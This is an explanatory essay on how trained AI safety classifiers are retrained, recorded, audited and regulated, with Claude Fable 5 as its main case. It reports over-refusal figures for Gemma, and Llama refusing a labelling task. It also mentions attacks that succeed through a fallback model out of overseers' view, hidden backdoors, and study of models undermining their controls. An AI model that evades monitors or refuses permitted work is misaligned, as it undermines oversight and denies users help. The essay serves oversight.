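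The safeguards were already broad at launch. Anthropic reported fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions, but the rate depended on the subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a fallback.

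Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing their scores gives an estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance. In the June system card, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 88.0%. These gaps understate how often the safeguards intervene, because Opus 4.8 takes over when they do and can solve many of the same tasks.

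Those results predate the retraining. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had come back less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmark showed that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The successors released in September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench. Paddo attributes this gap to cybersecurity safeguards being triggered by unrelated tasks.

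The increase from 3.7 to 5.1 points doesn't measure the effect of the June retraining, because the underlying model had also changed. To measure it, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same requests and publish the differences, much as an insurer shows which customers' premiums will change.

The blog also reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of the newer model, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The fallback model is weaker and can do less damage, but an overseer who tested only the classifier and the main model would have missed all of these attacks.

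### The biology classifier, narrowed

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. On August 7, it announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a new classifier had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could get answers to far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology.

To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, so professional biologists still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Blocked requests now go to the newer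 Claude Opus 5.

The 85% figure covers all fallbacks, not just mistaken ones. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 fallbacks were for requests Anthropic wants to block and 900 were for harmless ones. The new classifier might block all 100 and only 50 harmless requests, with no loss of protection. It might instead block 60 of the 100 and 90 harmless requests. Both cases give 150 fallbacks, but in the second, the classifier lets through 40 requests that the old one stopped.

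Anthropic's check makes the second case less likely, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The June announcement gave a block rate for one attack but no figure for the additional false positives. Both times, Anthropic published a figure for the type of error it had set out to reduce, but not for the type the change could have made worse.

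## Tracking changes and assigning responsibility

Unlike a written rule, a trained control can change without anyone editing the policy. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic replaced two of Claude Fable 5's classifiers without changing the product's name, and the results of tests that outsiders had run before the launch no longer described the product.

### Why retraining makes a new control

Retraining under the same policy can change decisions. The developer may add examples of a new attack, or have a language model write all the examples again. Even identical data can produce different decisions, as with the chemistry classifiers A and B described earlier. If a developer replaced A with B, the policy, the accuracy and the false-positive rate would stay the same, but the classifier would start allowing the paint company's requests and blocking the historian's.

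Test results therefore apply only to the weights that were tested. A developer can run a few hundred new requests on the replacement in minutes, but can't as easily repeat the 1,700 hours people spent attacking Anthropic's two-stage system. A control's behavior can also change while its weights stay fixed, if the developer moves the threshold or upgrades the chatbot whose activations a probe reads.

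Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding include its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. An approval could, for instance, apply only to one set of weights, at a threshold of 0.50, on version 3.2 of the chatbot.

### What a record has to hold

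To reproduce a control and judge it, an overseer needs at least these entries:

| Entry | What an overseer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Which text the labels were meant to follow |
| Data, and how people or models generated them | Whether the examples cover the whole policy |
| Labels, and who or what assigned them | Whether the labels apply the policy correctly |
| Objective | How heavily training penalized misses and wrongful blocks |
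| Optimizer settings, random seed and software versions | Whether someone else could repeat the training |
| Fingerprint of the weights | Whether the tested control is the one in use |
| Threshold and resulting action | Which errors the company preferred |
| Test results by policy category and user group | What the approver knew |
| Approver and date | Who accepted the remaining risk, and when |

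The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, just as a complete retraining does, so the hash can show that two files are identical but not how much they differ. For a steering vector, the record must include fingerprints of both the vector and the model, because the same vector has a different effect in another model.

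Even with every setting on record, repeating the training may not give the same weights, because small rounding differences between runs can add up. The developer should therefore keep the weights themselves, along with the versions it tested and discarded.

### A record of one threshold change

Suppose that a newly published attack scores 0.43 on a company's chemistry classifier, which blocks at 0.50, and the safety team wants to lower the threshold to 0.40. The weights don't change, so the record can refer to the training record by its fingerprint. All the details are invented:

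| Entry | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9f3c… | 9f3c… |
| Policy | Version 7 | Version 7 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Misses in 1,000 harmful test requests | 60 | 42 |
| Wrong flags in 100,000 harmless requests | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong flags in the 2,000 of these that chemists sent | 30 | 64 |
| Reason | Launch setting | Published attack scores 0.43 |
| Objection | None | Support team expects more complaints from chemists |
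| Approver and date | B. Lind, January 12 | A. Novak, March 3 |
| Next review | April 12 | April 3 |

Chemists send 2% of the harmless requests but receive 34 of the 40 additional wrong flags. Their false-positive rate rises from 1.5% to 3.2%, while the overall rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.09%.

The protection the company gets in return depends on how common harm is. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, the new threshold catches about two more of them and wrongly flags about 4,000 more harmless ones. Novak has in effect accepted roughly 2,000 wrongful blocks for each additional harmful request caught. That may be reasonable for chemical weapons, but nobody could have worked out the ratio from the 0.40 threshold alone. If the score were a true probability of harm, a threshold of 0.40 would mean that a miss is only 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful block. Nearly half of the newly blocked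 exchanges would also be harmful, but on this traffic only about one in 2,000 is. The record should state the assumed rate of harm, because Novak's decision depends on it.

### Labels that an auditor can recompute

Labels are often the hardest entry to judge, because most developers store the verdict without the steps that led to it. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a method that stores the steps. Their labels state which of two answers to a prompt is better, and developers use labels of this kind to teach chatbots when to refuse. The method works as follows:

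1. The language model Llama 3.3 70B gives the prompt a topic and answers five yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions. It answers four more about each answer, such as whether it is a refusal.
2. Eight hand-written rules turn these entries into one of five verdicts, which range from "helpful compliance" to "harmful compliance."
3. The answer with the better verdict wins. If the verdicts are equally good, or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

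If a student asks why a certain toxic gas forms, Llama should record a chemistry topic, an educational purpose and no request for a method. The rules then classify refusing as unjustified and answering as helpful, so the label favors the answer. If Llama wrongly records a request for a method, the rules classify refusing as justified and answering as harmful, so the label favors the refusal. An auditor can find the wrong entry, correct it and recompute the label without running Llama again.

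The method produced labels for 465 of 481 pairs, and software reproduced all 465 from the stored entries. But a reproducible label can still be wrong. Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama's entries for 200 prompts with the votes of six people. On the question about step-by-step instructions, Llama's entry differed from the human vote in 43 of 182 usable cases. In all 43, Llama marked the prompt as a request for steps and the people did not. For eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, Llama wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the entries. None of the prompts behind the 481 pairs led to such a response.

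The study also provides direct evidence that a control can change even when the policy does not. In an earlier version, Llama read the prompt again with each answer, and in 291 of the 481 pairs it interpreted the same prompt two ways. When Llama instead read each prompt once, without an answer, 65 of the 465 labels reversed, although the rules and the answers stayed the same. Lyu and Rahmani then trained the open model Gemma 4 12B five times on each set of labels. It refused 43.8% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones when trained on the earlier labels, and 40.8% when trained on the new ones. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts with either set.

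When Lyu and Rahmani had another model, GLM-4.5-Air, interpret the prompts, 46 labels reversed and 10 pairs lost their label. A record therefore has to name the labeling model and its instructions. This was an exploratory comparison on one model, and it doesn't show which labels were right. Lyu and Rahmani also didn't test whether human auditors find more mistakes with such records than without them.

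### Changes to the policy itself

An entry that reads "policy version 7" is of little use if nobody can tell how it differs from version 6. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will test models for dangerous capabilities and what they will do about the results. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how openly they revise these documents. The study covers twelve developers and traces 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu compared each material change with the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement.

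The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. For 252 of these (64%), a reader could not have learned from the account both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In 134 of those cases, the account mentioned the general kind of commitment. In the other 118 (30% of the 392 changes), it didn't mention the change at all. The remaining four revisions, all by xAI, came with no account.

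Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the stricter measure, developers made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened."

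The most reliable remedy Zhu found was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Claude models did much of the first coding and all the reliability checks, one person settled the disputes, and no second human coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample and put the silent share at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in Zhu's own coding. The broad result seems robust. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone hid changes on purpose, since changelog writers may simply summarize a revision by theme.

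If a developer weakens a commitment in its framework without disclosing it, an auditor who compares a classifier with the current framework will treat the weakened commitment as the standard. Zhu recommends that developers list each material change and its direction. Someone revising a classifier's policy could do the same, and link each change to the training run in which it took effect.

### Approving changes in advance

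Developers update safety controls too often for a full review of every version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with medical software that manufacturers keep retraining. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

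The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, including the test results a new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. A manufacturer can't use the plan to give the device a different purpose or to release a version that fails the tests.

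A plan for the chemistry classifier might let the developer add examples of new attacks and move the threshold between 0.35 and 0.50. Each new version would have to catch at least as many harmful requests in a fresh test set as the approved version does, and wrongly flag no more than 2% of chemists' requests. Novak's change would keep the threshold within the allowed range but wrongly flag 3.2% of chemists' requests, so it would need a full review. Extending the classifier to biology would also need a full review.

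The plan should compare every update with the version the reviewer originally approved. If each update were compared only with the previous version and could raise the miss rate by half a percentage point, ten permitted updates could raise it by five points.

This approach suits medical devices better than safety controls, because a manufacturer can check scan-reading software's results against patients' later diagnoses. Attackers will also switch to requests that the developer's tests don't cover. The plan would therefore need an expiry date, and people outside the training team should write the new tests.

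### Who answers for what

Six kinds of people make the decisions that shape a trained control, and each can cause a different fault:

| Role | Main choice | Fault that this person should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Policy author | What to block and which exceptions to make | The policy doesn't say how to treat students |
| Data supplier | Which examples to include and who labels them | All the difficult chemistry examples are harmful |
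| Trainer | Objective, settings and which version to keep | Nobody compared the versions' errors for different groups |
| Threshold setter | Which errors to prefer | Chemists receive most of the new wrong flags |
| Approver | Whether the evidence is good enough | The test reused requests from training |
| Deployer | Where the control runs and what happens after a flag | The company suspends accounts with a control approved only for blocking |

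One person may hold several of these roles, or the roles may be split among several companies, as when a bank uses a vendor's model. A deployer that buys a classifier can't inspect most of the earlier choices, but it still decides to rely on them.

Some people argue that nobody is responsible for a rule that nobody wrote. In the best-known version of this argument, the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they can control and foresee. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns can't fully control or foresee its behavior, and he called the result a responsibility gap. The toy classifier seems to have such a gap, because no engineer chose the −1.5 and everyone may have followed good practice, yet the control still lets through a dangerous request that mentions a chemistry course.

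We usually hold people responsible for a decision even if they couldn't foresee every specific harm. A drug company can't predict which patients will have a side effect, but we still hold it responsible for its trials and its decision to sell the drug. Similarly, a company whose control wrongly flags 0.05% of 10 million exchanges doesn't know which ones it will flag, but it knows to expect about 5,000. Someone looked at that number, or should have, before switching the control on. The people who chose the objective, accepted the evidence and deployed the control are therefore responsible for the rule it learned, including the parts they didn't expect.

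Matthias's argument is stronger for failures that no reasonable test would have found, such as a well-hidden backdoor. Blaming the approver for such a failure would be unfair. The company would still have to explain what happened and repair the control, because neither duty depends on blame. Similarly, product liability law often makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness.

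In practice, a gap is more likely to appear because each person in the chain says another is responsible, or because a choice looks like a technical detail. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example of the second from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, as if the model could have done the task. OpenAI chose to risk overstating the danger rather than missing it. She considers this defensible but objects that nothing in OpenAI's report distinguishes it from a technical decision. She proposes that the regulator publish a list of the steps that involve such judgments, and that developers state what they decided at each one.

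### Naming a person in advance

British financial regulators discourage blame-shifting by having banks name the responsible person before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager personally, but only if they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects a bank to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk.

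A manager can be held responsible for a system that other people built. In 2023, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system that had left many customers unable to use their accounts. A supplier had done much of the work, but the authority found that Abarca had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

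An AI company could similarly name one senior person for each important control. The test of reasonable steps would give that person a motive to keep good records, since Novak's best defense would be a file showing the test results, the objection and the reason for overruling it. The arrangement would fail if that person could not delay a release, because no one would be in charge of the control even though one person would be blamed if it failed.

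### What the law requires of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the first US state law aimed at the safety of the most advanced models. Its main disclosure duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about these matters.

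Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The framework has to explain how the developer determines that a modified model needs a new report, so the developer largely decides whether a retrained classifier requires one. Novak's threshold change might not require any disclosure. A justification also doesn't have to list what changed, which is Zhu's main criticism of the law. The section doesn't require a developer to name the person responsible for a decision. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large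 developers from $100 million to $500 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, without which the state would mostly have to rely on trust.

The European Union can demand more. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, the office can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risks, and have a provider restrict or withdraw a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models,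 block market access* adds that the office can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office may also commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

With these powers, the office could ask for the full history of a classifier's thresholds. It says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues," which are confidential, so outsiders may never learn what it asked. The EU's code of practice also requires companies that sign it to send the office each framework update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The office can therefore check for silent revisions at any time, though it can't recover reasons the developer never wrote down.

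### How much assurance an audit provides

A regulator or customer who can't inspect a control may rely on an outside auditor, but audits vary widely in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Time and access | Problems it could find | Problems it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to months; querying the model, with blocking classifiers on or off | Dangers that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
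| 2, moderate | Months; some internals, logs, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting | Faults outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; all models, data and decisions | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million a year |

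Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible in January 2026 and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters a great deal for trained controls. A level 1 auditor can switch blocking classifiers off and compare the results, but that wouldn't have been enough to test Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which could use steering vectors and altered prompts. A level 2 auditor can remove and examine every safeguard, read the decision records, and check that the audited model is the one in use. That auditor could verify Novak's record, which a level 1 auditor would largely have to take on trust from the company.

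### Assessors inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, two leading developers have let outside assessors work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses risks that arise earlier, and that safety also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. An outsider who tests a classifier can't discover that the company never switched it on for some internal use.

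In October, Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Assessors are supposed to see that information and report their conclusions.

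OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their access is narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors. Apollo Research did secure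 the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can judge how much to trust a report that finds no problems.

METR's first reports under the new arrangement at Anthropic, published on November 5, examine how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. They show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it could publish that disagreement.

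METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the assessors had found most informative. The assessors had the right to tell readers which conclusions depended on redacted material. In a similar report on a classifier, assessors might say that a threshold had changed without good reason but leave out the threshold and the reason.

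A committee of the UK Parliament asked about the redactions in late November. In a December 4 letter, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information, saying it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."
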